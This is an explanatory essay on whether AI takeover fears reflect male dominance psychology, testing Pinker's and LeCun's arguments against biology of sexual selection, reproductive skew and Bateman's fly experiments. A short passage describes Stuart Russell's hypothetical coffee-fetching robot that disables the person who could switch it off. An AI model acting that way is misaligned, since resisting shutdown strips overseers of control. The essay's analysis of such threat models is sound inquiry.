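# Sexual selection, reproductive skew and sex differences in dominance seeking

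## What does Pinker claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Sexual selection is selection on traits that arises from competition for mates or their gametes (sperm and eggs). Charles Darwin used the idea to explain features that seem useless or even harmful for survival, such as the peacock's tail, and biologists have since used it to explain much of the fighting, threatening and display among animals. It is strongest where individuals differ greatly in reproductive success, the number of offspring they leave. In many species a few males father many young and others father none, while females differ less. Inequality in reproductive success among members of one sex is called reproductive skew.

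Skew describes how unevenly offspring are spread among individuals. If ten males and ten females raise twenty young, both sexes average two each, because every offspring has one father and one mother. But if each female raises two and one male fathers eleven, the other nine males have nine between them, and some probably have none. Whatever helped the successful male (size, weapons, readiness to fight, high rank) will be more common in the next generation, to the extent that his young inherit it. A female in the same group could not have had eleven young by driving off her rivals.

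Many biologists and psychologists apply this reasoning to people. They argue that men compete harder for status than women do, and more often violently, because the men who won such contests in the past left more children. Nearly every step is disputed, including how much men varied in the number of children they had, how much females compete, and how much social roles explain what men and women do now. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has also applied the reasoning to artificial intelligence, to explain why a machine much cleverer than people might not want to rule them.

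### The claim and its versions

Pinker (2015) wrote *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* for the website Edge, which had asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. He argues that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. He attributes history's despots and serial killers to natural selection acting on "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate." He finds it telling that so few forecasters imagine an AI developing "along female lines," able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocents or dominate civilization.

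The passage is only a few sentences long, and Pinker does not say in it that males evolved to compete for mates. Readers have to infer this from his mention of the alpha male and testosterone and his contrast with females. The inference is natural because sexual selection is the usual explanation for why a wish to dominate would be stronger in males.

Three years later, Pinker restated the argument without mentioning testosterone or female lines. In *We’re told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article he adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he again accuses the pessimists of confusing intelligence with motivation. But he now attributes the link between the two in humans to natural selection as such, "an inherently competitive process" that left human reasoning bundled with "goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources." A system that people designed, he argues, could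 just as easily resemble the shmoos, creatures in the comic strip *Li'l Abner* who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for human diners. He repeated this passage almost word for word in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*.

Pinker's claim has a narrow version, about a history peculiar to males, and a broad version, about competition of every kind. The broad version covers females too, since they have been through natural selection for just as long as males. Evidence that females fight hard for rank when food is short would count against the narrow version but not the broad one.

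In 2019 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave more of the biology in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They wrote that intelligence is an adaptation like horns or claws, and no more generates a drive for domination than horns do. In their account, people conflate intelligence with that drive because intelligence helped individuals among our primate ancestors rise socially and reproduce. LeCun and Zador suggested that a species descended from elephants or orangutans might not make the same mistake. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, whereas the males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest mate with receptive females. Orangutans are largely solitary; the females do not seek dominance, and competing males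 occasionally fight over access to them. LeCun and Zador concluded from such cases that dominance seeking is "more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence."

Their essay gives two explanations of how evolution leads to domination. The first is mating, as in the elephants. The second is that evolution gave organisms an instinct to stay alive, which leads to an impulse to dominate, and that AI has no such instinct because it never had to evolve one. These explanations conflict somewhat, because a female elephant presumably wants to stay alive as much as a male does. If the survival instinct were enough to produce a drive for dominance, she should have that drive too. LeCun has also made the claim about people in general, without mentioning sex differences. Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission* reports his view that humans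 are hardwired for either dominance or submission.

The argument has been discussed for years. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, took up the suggestion about female lines. In 2022, in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Pinker was still objecting to the idea of a tool with "an alpha-male lust for domination." In September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accused him of saying, or helping others to say, that "we're only scared of AI because we're male." Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, called the accusation puzzling and stood by his opinion that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. Two months later, he discussed the subject again on Michael Shermer's podcast, in the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, which covered whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

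Pinker had other reasons for calm in 2015, including his view that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow." That view has held up poorly. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) could reply that each generation of models had outdone the last, and that an internal OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But Pinker's claim about motives does not depend on the pace of progress, because a brilliant machine could still have no interest in ruling anyone.

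### The premises

Laid out in steps, the narrow version of the argument runs like this:

1. Intelligence does not supply goals.
2. Natural selection built the human wish to dominate.
3. The selection that built it was mainly competition among males for mates.
4. Nothing else would produce such a wish.
5. AI systems have no history of that kind.

How many of these conditions must hold depends on the conclusion. In his more careful sentences, Pinker claims only that megalomania is "not an inevitable feature of intelligent systems." The separation of intelligence from goals is nearly enough by itself to support this, because it shows that a superhuman machine without ambition is possible. LeCun and Zador make a stronger claim. They ask why a sentient AI would want to take over the world and answer, "It wouldn't." That claim requires ruling out every source of that desire other than intelligence,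 and the essays offer the least argument for this step.

Biologists can test the premise about mating more directly than the other premises. If it is false, and the human wish to dominate came mostly from struggles over food and safety, Pinker can still use the broad version of his argument from 2018, because machines did not evolve through those struggles either. But both versions fail if something other than an evolutionary history can produce the wish, because a machine without that history could still have it.

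Pinker points out in the Popular Science version that jet planes have surpassed eagles at flying, yet nobody worries that they will swoop down and seize our cattle. Flight and the taste for prey are separate traits that evolved in the same bird. But jets can fly even though they didn't evolve, so the comparison leaves open whether wanting power is like the eagle's appetite, which no engineer would think of adding, or like flight, which a machine can acquire in another way.

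The machines' own history involves no mating, but it may involve some form of selection, since developers try out many versions of a system and keep the ones that perform best.

### What "dominate" means

The essays use "dominate," "take over" and "seek power" more or less interchangeably, but research on animals and people requires finer distinctions. Dominance is priority over others gained by force, threat or intimidation, as when a bull elephant drives a rival away from a female. Prestige is rank that others grant freely, usually for skill or generosity, as when younger surgeons bring their hard cases to an admired colleague. Status is rank in a group on any basis, including dominance and prestige. Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, including control of resources and other agents, and it need not involve rank. For example, an obscure official who decides which permits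 are approved has considerable power but perhaps very little status.

Pinker uses the biology of dominance to answer a fear about power, which is a different thing. A machine that gained control of an electricity grid would have power over millions of people without having outranked anybody. The distinction also matters for LeCun and Zador's remark that the people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest among us, because people reach such positions through prestige and alliances as well as intimidation.

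An individual can also want rank for its own sake or as a means to something else. Someone who wants it for its own sake will enjoy a title without pay or authority and will keep competing after every other need is met, while someone who wants it as a means will give it up as soon as an easier route to the goal opens up. Outsiders find it hard to tell these motives apart because rank nearly always brings other benefits.

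Pinker's evolutionary argument is about the desire to dominate as an end in itself. In 2015 he also acknowledged a different worry, that an AI might be so good at attaining a goal, "like commandeering energy," that it would trample on human safety. He treated this as an engineering problem and answered it with fail-safe precautions and plenty of time to test them, without appealing to selection or testosterone.

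Finally, the reason a trait evolved is different from what triggers it in an individual. People eat because they are hungry or because the food smells good, and hardly ever because they have calculated how starvation would affect their reproductive success. Similarly, a man may fight over an insult without thinking about women or children, and competition for mates could still be the reason men's tempers work as they do. A childless tyrant is therefore not a counterexample to the mating theory. If a hormone turned out to trigger dominance seeking, the hormone would be an immediate cause, and it would still be unclear whether the trait evolved because it won mates, food or something else.

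### Three explanations and what each predicts

A drive for power might have evolved through competition for mates. Individuals that beat their rivals would have had more mates and so more offspring, which would have spread the drive. It might also have evolved through competition for other things an animal needs, such as food, territory, nest sites and protection for itself and its young. But both sexes need food and protection, so this kind of competition gives no general reason for the drive to be distinctively male.

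The third account does not require selection to have built any such drive. An agent that can plan will often seek resources, allies and its own survival because it recognizes that they would help it reach its other goals. In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has "no desire for power" but still disables the person who might switch it off.

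All three explanations predict ambitious men, so an example of an ambitious man does not help us choose among them. We need cases where the predictions differ.

| | Competition for mates | Competition for other resources and safety | Means-end reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Females | Seek dominance less than males in most species | Seek it wherever rank brings food, territory or safety for the young | Seek power as much as males do, if their goals and opportunities are alike |
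| Species in which females compete for males | Females fight and threaten more than males | The sex with more to gain from the contested resource fights more | The reversal makes no difference by itself |
| Sterile animals | Do not fight for rank or territory | Fight for territory and food when their relatives benefit | Seek control only if they can plan |
| Machines | Have no drive for power unless people put one there | Have none unless selection has favoured machines that win resources | Seek power if they have goals it would serve, and enough foresight and opportunity |

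These are tendencies, not strict deductions, and some seemingly decisive evidence fits more than one explanation. For example, we would expect female elephants to lack a clear hierarchy if the mating theory is right, but also if their food is spread too widely for any animal to guard, because rank would then gain a female very little. Separating the two explanations would require studying females whose food comes in patches worth fighting over.

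The explanations can also be true together. If a good territory brings a male bird both food and females, his fight for land is partly a fight for mates. Some biologists use the term "social selection" for competition among members of a species over any resource, including mates, partly because competition for mates is so hard to separate from competition for other resources. This makes sterile animals valuable as evidence, since a sterile worker ant that fights over territory cannot be using it to attract a mate.

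## Why should males compete for mates more than females do?

Darwin distinguished two forms of sexual selection, competition for mates among members of the same sex and choice of mates by members of the other sex. Competition favours antlers, tusks and bulk, while choice favours songs and bright feathers. Only competition leads directly to dominance, because a peacock can attract a peahen without driving any other peacock away. Darwin observed that males usually compete and females usually choose. But Trivers (1972), in *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection*, pointed out that Darwin lacked a general framework to connect this pattern with parental care, death rates and the ratio of the sexes.

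### Eggs, sperm and extra mates

Modern explanations usually begin with anisogamy, the difference in size between the sexes' gametes. Females by definition make the larger gametes, and because eggs are large, females make few of them. Males make small sperm in enormous numbers. In 1948 the geneticist Angus Bateman, who had bred fruit flies, argued that this difference is the basic reason males compete for mates. A female can have only as many young as she has eggs, and one male usually provides enough sperm for all of them. A male's success depends on how many eggs he can fertilize, so a second mate might double his offspring, while a second mate for a female might add none. Biologists call the average gain in offspring per extra mate the Bateman gradient.

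Bateman made the link to gametes in a short passage without any mathematics. Lehtonen (2022), in *Bateman gradients from first principles*, supplied the mathematics, starting from a formula for how often gametes meet and fuse. If *N*<sub>x</sub> gametes of one type share a nest with *N*<sub>y</sub> of the other, the number of fertilisations is

$$f(N_x,N_y)=N_xN_y\,\frac{e^{aN_x}-e^{aN_y}}{N_xe^{aN_x}-N_ye^{aN_y}}$$

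where *a* measures how easily the gametes find each other. The formula treats the two types alike, so any difference between the sexes has to come from the numbers we put in.

Suppose a female releases ten eggs and a male releases a hundred sperm. When fertilisation is easy (*a* = 1), a pair produces ten embryos. A female who brings a second male to her nest still has ten embryos, while a male who brings a second female has twenty. When fertilisation is hard (*a* = 0.01), a pair produces only about 6.2. A second male then raises the female's total to 8.6, while a second female raises the male's total to 12.1, a gain more than twice as large.

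Lehtonen got the same result for animals that spawn in groups, where a male who spreads his sperm over more groups has less of it competing with itself. The one exception was internal fertilisation with very few sperm per egg and poor odds of fertilisation. A female can then gain more than a male, because each extra mate brings more sperm to her eggs. Henshaw, Jones and Schärer (2022), in *Anisogamy explains why males benefit more from additional matings*, doubt that internal fertilisers often run so short of sperm. They also note that in these models animals get extra mates without effort or risk, and males provide no care. In nature, a male may have to search for weeks or suffer a torn neck to get a mate.

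### Parental investment and the queue for mates

Trivers replaced investment in gametes with a broader quantity, parental investment, which he defined as anything a parent does for one offspring that improves its chance of surviving and reduces the parent's ability to invest in other offspring. A bird that attacks a fox near its nest burns few calories but may die, so its investment is large. Fighting a rival for a mate is not parental investment, because it does nothing for the young.

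In this account, the sex that invests more per offspring becomes a scarce resource for the other. A male who gives nothing but sperm can benefit from the investment of several females at once, so males compete for females. Trivers expected females to compete for males wherever fathers invest more than mothers, as in some birds whose males do all the incubating. He also noted that a modest difference in investment might have no effect. If a male gives each chick more than half of what its mother gives, he may be unable to support two broods, in which case he gains little by fighting for a second female.

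In 1977 the ecologists Stephen Emlen and Lewis Oring drew attention to the operational sex ratio, the ratio of males to females ready to mate at a given time. In 1991 Tim Clutton-Brock and Amanda Vincent traced this ratio to potential reproductive rates, meaning how fast members of each sex could produce young if they never had to wait for a mate.

Suppose a species has equal numbers of adult males and females, and each brood occupies the mother for 90 days and the father for one. If a female then takes ten days to find her next mate, she breeds once every 100 days. A male could in principle breed a hundred times in that period, but the average male also breeds only once, because every mating involves one male and one female. He is busy for one day and available for the other 99, so on any given day there are about ten available males for each available female.

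### Why the average male cannot outbreed the average female

Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if the sexes are equally numerous, males and females must average the same number of young, however much sperm the males make. Biologists call this the Fisher condition, after the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. They have often overlooked it when arguing that males abandon their young because they can replace them faster than females can. *Why do females care more than males?* (Queller, 1997) builds a model of parental care around the condition.

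Jennions and Fromhage (2017) warn in *Not all sex ratios are equal* that the condition does not apply to every reproductive measure and every sex ratio. Scimex's *'Extreme polygamy' may be pushing male elephant seals to an early grave* reported that male survival among elephant seals on Macquarie Island drops to about 50% after the age of about eight, compared with about 80% for females. This leaves more females per surviving male, but the average for all males that reached maturity has to include those that died. If equal numbers of males and females mature, average lifetime reproductive success is the same for both sexes.

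Kokko and Jennions (2008), in *Parental investment, sexual selection and sex ratios*, used the Fisher condition to criticise Trivers's explanation of why mothers usually do more of the caring. Trivers had argued that a mother has already invested more than the father, so she loses more if the young die. Dawkins and Carlisle had called this reasoning the Concorde fallacy in 1976, after the airliner whose backers kept funding it because they had already spent so much. A female is as closely related to a newborn full brother as to her own newborn. If both would benefit equally from her care, she has no evolutionary reason to prefer the one she has already invested more in.

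Past effort can matter if it changes what a parent can do next. But a mother depleted by producing eggs might lose more from further care than the father would. Growing less while providing care can also reduce a female's later reproduction more than a male's, because in many species larger females produce more eggs. Biologists use this argument about growth to explain why fathers provide more care than mothers in many egg-laying fish.

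Trivers also argued that a male who stays with his young loses chances to mate with other females. Kokko and Jennions replied that a male with many rivals might do better to look after the young he already has. They predicted from their model that, without some further difference between the sexes, mothers and fathers would evolve to share care equally.

Eight years later, *Coevolution of parental investment and sexually selected traits drives sex-role divergence* (Fromhage and Jennions, 2016) helped to overturn that prediction by correcting how the earlier model calculated the effect of caring on a parent's future reproduction. In a stable population, a parent who returns to the search for mates next month has the same prospects as one who returns today. Caring therefore reduces a parent's expected future offspring only because the parent may die before it can return. With this correction,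 selection in the basic model determines how much care a brood gets but not which parent provides it, and even a slight difference between the sexes can lead one of them to provide all the care.

Fromhage and Jennions then let competitive traits evolve alongside care. The sex that cares less gains more from weapons and ornaments. These traits make life more dangerous, including while the animal is looking after young, so this sex evolves to care even less. This feedback turns a small initial difference into a large one, unless two parents working together achieve much more than one could.

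Queller identified two reasons why mothers usually evolve to provide the care. First, when females mate with several males, a male may have fathered only some of the brood he is guarding, while the female is the mother of all of it. Second, only males who have mated have young to abandon. Where some males mate much more than others, these males have better prospects than the average male, so they gain more from deserting than they would with average prospects.

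Comparisons between species suggest that the difference between eggs and sperm matters mainly as a starting point. *Degree of anisogamy is unrelated to the intensity of sexual selection* (Mokos, Scheuring and colleagues, 2021) compared 64 species and found that how much larger eggs were than sperm did not predict how much more strongly sexual selection acted on males. Selection on males was stronger where females did a larger share of the care. The team had to estimate many missing values, including almost half of the testis weights, but Lehtonen's formula suggests why the size difference might not matter. Once there is enough sperm to fertilise every egg, a thousand times more makes no difference.

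### Measuring inequality

Since the averages are equal, biologists look for the sex difference in how offspring are spread around the average and in how much each extra mate adds. They use three measures. The opportunity for selection, *I*, is the variance in reproductive success divided by the square of its mean:

$$I=\frac{\text{variance in number of offspring}}{(\text{mean number of offspring})^2}$$

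The opportunity for sexual selection, *I*<sub>s</sub>, is the same fraction with mates in place of offspring. The Bateman gradient is the slope of the line that best fits a plot of offspring against mates:

$$\beta=\frac{\text{covariance of mates and offspring}}{\text{variance in number of mates}}$$

Suppose ten females each mate once and have 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 4, 5, 3, 5 and 4 young. One male mates with the first four females, another with the next three, a third with the next two and a fourth with the last. These males have 16, 12, 8 and 4 young, and the other six males have no mates and so no young. There are forty young in all, so both sexes average four. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which for males is (144 + 64 + 16 + 0 + 6 × 16) ÷ 10 = 32.

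| | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of young | 4 | 4 |
| Variance in number of young | 32 | 0.4 |
| *I* | 2 | 0.025 |
| *I*<sub>s</sub> | 2 | 0 |
| Bateman gradient | 4 young per mate | No estimate possible |

The female gradient is missing because every female had exactly one mate, so we can't tell from this group how a second mate would have affected a female's number of offspring. To compare species with different family sizes, researchers first divide each animal's number of mates and number of offspring by the averages for its sex, as *Sexual selection in females and the evolution of polyandry* recommends. On that scale, the male gradient here is 1.

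The example also illustrates Queller's point about desertion. The ten males average one mate each, but the four who mated at all average 2.5.

*I* sets an upper limit on how much selection could change any trait in one generation, so selection can be weak even when *I* is high. If the four successful males were no larger, fiercer or healthier than the other six, selection on those traits would be zero even though *I* is 2.

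### From unequal mating to fighting for rank

Instead of fighting his rivals, a male can search for females faster than they do, produce more sperm, or stay with the mate he has. Kokko and Jennions cite white widow spiders, whose males put so much into mating with a single female that they often lose the tips of their copulatory organs. Fighting benefits a male most when he can keep others away from several females. This requires that the females be close together and that not too many be fertile at once.

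Southern elephant seals come close to meeting these conditions. Males arrive on the beach first and fight until they have settled a hierarchy. Pregnant females come a few weeks later, crowd together, give birth and nurse their pups for about 24 days, becoming fertile only in the last few days before they return to sea. A dominant male positions himself in the middle of the harem and drives other males off. On the Kerguelen Islands, *Offspring sex ratio increases with paternal reproductive success* traced 540 pups to 58 fathers, an average of more than nine pups each. *Extreme polygyny among southern elephant seals on Sea Lion Island, Falkland Islands* (Fabiani, Galimberti and colleagues, 2004) found that only about 28% of males bred, and that observed matings gave a good estimate of how unevenly males fathered pups.

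In such a colony, a male who avoids fights will probably leave no offspring, so he has less to lose by taking risks than a female who can expect to raise a pup without fighting. Readiness to fight should therefore spread among males until the pups they lose through injury and early death offset the extra pups they gain by fighting.

Savanna baboons are a harder test, because several adult males live with the females all year and no male can guard all of them. In 1962 the primatologist Stuart Altmann proposed that rank works like a place in a queue. If only one female is receptive, the top male mates with her, and if two are receptive, the second male mates too. Suppose six of ten infants are conceived when their mother is the only receptive female, and four when two females are receptive at once. The top male should then father eight infants (all six and half of the four), the second male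 two, and the third male none, though the third may be almost as strong as the second.

Watching baboons mate is not enough to test this idea. Alberts, Buchan and Altmann (2006) explained in *Sexual selection in wild baboons* that some matings happen out of sight, some males may save their efforts for the females most likely to conceive, and sperm from different males may compete inside the female. Their genetic analysis supported the queue model. In Amboseli, Kenya, high-ranking males mate more and sire more young than low-ranking ones, according to *Canine Length in Wild Male Baboons*. But a male's rank rises when he reaches adulthood and declines as he ages. Some of the inequality in any one year is therefore between males in their prime and younger or older males, and it shrinks when biologists count offspring over whole lives.

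### When rank predicts paternity poorly

The link between rank and paternity varies widely, even among closely related species. *Female fertile phase synchrony, and male mating and reproductive skew* reports that alpha males fathered 12 of 14 infants in two groups of crested macaques. In a semi-free-ranging group of Japanese macaques in Austria, *Twenty-three-year demographic history of the Affenberg Japanese macaques* found that the three top-ranking males fathered only 10 of the 43 infants whose fathers could be identified. Sixteen subordinates fathered the other 33. The top three still averaged somewhat more infants each, 3.3 compared with about two for those subordinates.

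*Mate-guarding and paternity in mandrills* lists conditions that weaken the link. Several females may be fertile at once, so a male guarding one leaves the others free. When there are more rivals, a male has more of them to keep away, and more of them sneak matings. Females may also prefer a lower-ranking male or mate with several males. Crowding can even make fighting ability less useful. Kokko and Jennions describe the bitterling, a small European fish whose large males normally defend territories. When males become very numerous, the large ones stop defending territories and spawn in groups alongside smaller males, so selection for size weakens as the surplus of males grows.

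Observers can also misjudge which males are succeeding. Paternity in California sea lions seems to be less concentrated in a few males than their territories on beaches crowded with females would suggest. Flatz, González-Suárez and colleagues (2012), in *Weak Polygyny in California Sea Lions*, could trace only 30% of pups at one colony and 15% at another to the territorial males they had sampled, and few of the remaining pups seemed to share a father. Elephant seals vary too. In a small colony on the South Shetland Islands, geneticists sampled 33 adult males and 290 pups over eight years, matched only 31 of the pups to a father, and found the most successful male had fathered seven.

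Male bonobos share paternity more unequally than primatologists expected. Genetic tests in three populations found pronounced inequality, even though many females are receptive at the same time, which should have made it harder for a few males to monopolize them. At Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, males of different ranks copulate at similar rates. However, *Comparable Overall Copulation Rates Yet Rank‐Biased Access to Likely Fertile Females* reports that high-ranking males get more of the matings with females who are likely to be fertile, which is a likely reason for the inequality.

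### Inequality by luck

Males can also differ greatly in mating success when none of them is better than the rest. Suppose each of the ten females in the worked example had picked a male at random. On average, three or four of the ten males would have had no mates, and the expected *I*<sub>s</sub> would be 0.9, nearly half the value in the example.

Chance creates the most inequality in mating success when matings are few. If *N* males obtain *k* matings at random, the expected *I*<sub>s</sub> is (*N* − 1) ÷ *k*. With ten males, this is 9 after the first mating, 0.9 after ten and 0.1 after ninety. A biologist who watches only briefly will therefore see great inequality whether or not the males are competing.

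*Disentangling the causes of temporal variation in the opportunity for sexual selection* compared field data from several species with simulations of random mating. The observed inequality often fell within the range expected by chance, especially early in a study. But among male squirrel monkeys, inequality exceeded that in the simulations by the third day, and the male who obtained 70% of the observed copulations was also the largest.

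## Do measurements across animals bear Bateman out?

Bateman's 1948 fruit fly experiment was for decades the main evidence that males gain more than females from extra mates. Few biologists noticed it until Trivers used it in 1972, but by 2007 it had nearly a thousand citations.

### Bateman's bottles

In more than sixty trials, Bateman put three virgin males and three virgin females, or five of each, into a milk bottle for three or four days and later counted their offspring. He had no DNA tests, so he used visible mutations to identify the parents. Each fly in a bottle carried one copy of a different dominant mutation, such as curled wings, brown eyes or missing hairs, and a normal copy of the same gene.

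If a curly-winged male fly mated with a hairless female, a quarter of their offspring should have inherited both mutations, a quarter only the father's, a quarter only the mother's and a quarter neither. Offspring with both mutations proved that those two adults had mated, while offspring with only curly wings proved that the male had bred, but not with whom. Bateman did not record the flies' behaviour, so he counted each fly's mates using only the offspring with two mutations.

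Bateman reported that males varied more than females in their number of mates and their number of offspring. He also reported that males had more offspring when they had more mates, while extra mates made little difference to how many offspring females had. Biologists later named these three conclusions Bateman's principles.

The conclusion about females came from one of two graphs. Bateman ran the experiment in six series, which differed in the ages and ancestry of the flies. He drew one graph of offspring against mates for series 1 to 4 and another for series 5 and 6. A female's number of offspring levels off after one mate in the graph for series 5 and 6, which textbooks later reprinted, but keeps rising in the graph for series 1 to 4. Bateman separated the two groups because series 5 and 6 "differed somewhat from the rest." He noted that those flies came from crosses with inbred strains,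 but so did the flies in series 4.

Snyder and Gowaty (2007), in *A Reappraisal of Bateman’s Classic Study of Intrasexual Selection*, plotted all six of Bateman’s series together. Each extra mate was associated with about 28 more offspring for a male and 21 more for a female, and the margins of error overlapped. Bateman could have claimed these figures as the first evidence that females benefit from having several mates.

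Snyder and Gowaty also found that males averaged more offspring than females in six of nine comparisons, which is impossible when every fly has one mother and one father. Many of the females were only a day old at the start, and females mature at about four days, so some had little chance to mate twice. Bateman had also treated flies in the same bottle as independent of each other, although one male's success may reduce another's. When Snyder and Gowaty treated each bottle, rather than each fly, as one data point, the number of offspring varied significantly more among males than among females in only two of the nine comparisons. Still, it varied more among males in all nine, and a test that combined the nine results clearly supported Bateman's conclusion.

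Even a real difference in variance need not come from competition. Snyder and Gowaty simulated bottles in which flies mated with any available partner they met, and males were ready to mate again after an hour and females after 36 hours. The males' variance in number of mates was about 3.1 times the females', compared with 2.9 times in Bateman's bottles. Chance meetings produced more variation among males because they could mate again so much sooner.

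### The missing offspring

Bateman's method worked only if flies that inherited a mutation from each parent survived as well as their siblings. This was doubtful because seven of his ten mutations were lethal to any fly that inherited two copies. *No evidence of sexual selection in a repetition of Bateman’s classic study* (Gowaty, Kim and Anderson, 2012) repeated his first three series with nine of the ten mutations. Only 15% of the 8,093 offspring, bred in 46 bottles, carried a mutation from each parent, instead of the expected 25%.

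When all of a pair's double-mutant offspring died, the pair seemed never to have mated. Of the 43 males who appeared to have no mates, 15 had fathered a total of 245 offspring, while only 4 of the 21 apparently unmated females had offspring. The method therefore wrongly counted more males than females as unmated, which could exaggerate how much males varied in number of mates.

Competition for mates could not have caused the shortage of double mutants, because it affects which flies breed but not how their young inherit mutations. The team checked this by keeping single pairs in vials, where no fly could choose a partner or fight off a rival. Double mutants were still scarce, at about 20%.

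Gowaty and colleagues concluded that this method cannot test for sexual selection, so they did not calculate any gradients. They did not find that sexual selection was absent from their bottles, although the paper's title is easy to misread that way.

In 2011 Thierry Hoquet found Bateman's handwritten laboratory notes. In *Bateman's Data* (2020), Hoquet, Bridges and Gowaty analysed each of the 65 bottles in the notes separately. They discarded 27 in which the mutations did not appear in the expected proportions, including every bottle in series 6, which had supplied two-thirds of the bottles behind the textbook graph. Of the remaining 38 bottles, four showed a significant sex difference in variance in number of offspring, one in variance in number of mates, and none in the Bateman gradient. Hoquet and colleagues concluded that Bateman's data are inconsistent with Bateman's principles.

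That goes further than the evidence allows. Most of these bottles held three flies of each sex, so the males' variance had to be at least 39 times the females' for the difference to be significant on the standard test. Hoquet and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may have been too small. Their table shows that males varied more than females in number of offspring in 32 of the 38 bottles. If the sexes did not differ, a result at least that favourable to Bateman would occur by chance about once in 80,000 tries.

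They didn't combine the bottles because flies compete only with others in the same bottle. But counting the bottles in which males varied more than females doesn't require flies to compete across bottles. A better objection is that luck could also produce the pattern, as in the simulation where females took longer to recover. Bateman was probably right that his males were more unequal than his females, but his claim that females gain little from a second mate was always weak.

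### Beyond fruit flies

Biologists had much better evidence by the time the notebooks came out. *Darwinian sex roles confirmed across the animal kingdom* (Janicke, Häderer and colleagues, 2016) combined 72 studies of 66 species, excluding Bateman's own.

| Measure | Males compared with females | *P* |
|---|---|---|
| Bateman gradient | Steeper (*d* = 0.344) | 0.033 |
| Variation in number of offspring | About 54% greater | 0.022 |
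| Variation in number of mates | About 16% greater | 0.343 |

*P* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the sexes were really the same, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The effect size *d* is normally the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation, with 0.2 counting as small and 0.8 as large. Here the team calculated it from statistical tests comparing the male and female slopes, so it can't be converted into a number of offspring. The percentages compare the square roots of *I* and *I*<sub>s</sub>, which are standard deviations divided by means.

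The difference in gradients is modest, and its margin of error runs from just above zero to about 0.66. The result for number of mates fits poorly with Bateman's account, because he thought unequal mating made males' numbers of offspring so unequal. Janicke and colleagues reasonably reply that *I*<sub>s</sub> is a disputed measure, partly because it mixes competition with chance. But they also found signs that imprecise studies were more likely to be published when males had the higher value, so the true difference in mating may be even smaller than 16%.

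Another bias probably works in the opposite direction. Biologists like to test theories on exceptions, so the sample probably overrepresents species whose females compete for males, such as some pipefish. The average for all animals could then be more male-biased than the table suggests.

The species differed far more than sampling error could explain. Sexual selection was more strongly male-biased where only mothers cared for the young, as Trivers would have predicted. Patterns of care accounted for about a third of the variation in the difference between male and female gradients. In bony fishes, the sexes hardly differed in their gradients or in how much their number of offspring varied.

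The answer can also depend on when biologists count the young. Snyder and Gowaty cite a study of song sparrows in which males varied more than females in eggs fertilised or laid, but less in young that left the nest. In the California mouse, a monogamous rodent, females varied more than males in number of mates.

### How much of the inequality is inherited?

If males differ in their number of young only because of luck, their sons will not inherit those differences. In *Stronger net selection on males across animals* (2021), Winkler and colleagues therefore examined genetic variation in reproductive success and lifespan, using 101 paired estimates for males and females from 26 species. They used "net selection" to mean the total selection against harmful mutations across the genome.

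Genetic variation in reproductive success was greater in males than in females, probably because a mutation that weakens a female mainly reduces how many young she can produce, while one that weakens a male can also make him lose mates to rivals. The team found no such difference for lifespan, where competition for mates should matter less. The difference appeared in polygamous species but not in monogamous ones, as the theory predicts, though the team calls this comparison preliminary because monogamy had evolved only three times in their sample.

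These results suggest that luck doesn't explain the whole male excess. But they also undermine the use of *I* as a shortcut for estimating inherited variation. In a simple comparison, the total variation in reproductive success accounted for only about 3% of the differences in genetic variation among males and 1% among females. A species whose males have very unequal numbers of offspring may therefore have little inherited variation for selection to act on.

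### Females gain from extra mates too

The female slope can be shallower than the male slope without being flat. *Sexual selection in females and the evolution of polyandry* combined 120 estimates of the female slope from 84 studies of 77 species. On average, females with more mates had more offspring, with a correlation of 0.38 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was still 0.33 in estimates that left out females who had not mated, so it arose not only because a female needs one mate to breed.

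The correlation was 0.50 when researchers inferred mates from the paternity of the young, but 0.23 when they watched the animals mate. Paternity tests miss matings that produce no young. A female with one surviving offspring can have only one detectable mate, even if she mated with five males, while a female with ten offspring may have several. Having more young can therefore make a female appear to have had more mates.

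Females can also get more mates because they are more fertile, since males of many species prefer fertile females. And even if extra mates do bring a female more young, she may not have to compete for mates if males are always available. The correlations are evidence against Bateman's view that females gain nothing from mating again after the first time, but they don't show that females compete for males.

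### When a gradient misleads

The same problem affects males. Suppose small males average one mate and ten young, while large, healthy males average two mates and fifteen young with each, because the most fertile females prefer them. A graph of offspring against mates then rises from ten to thirty, as though a second mate added twenty young. But a small male given a second mate like his first would gain only ten. Health and size affect both the number of mates and the number of young per mate, a problem called confounding.

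Sanghvi, Henshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing confounded Bateman gradients*, simulated nine scenarios. In one, a male's number of mates was unrelated to his other traits or those of his mates. In the other eight, it was correlated with such a trait, so that males with more mates had, for example, more sperm, less sperm or more fertile partners. Correlations with the females' eggs distorted the Bateman gradient more than correlations with the males' sperm did, especially when eggs were few, sperm were plentiful and rivals' sperm did not compete.

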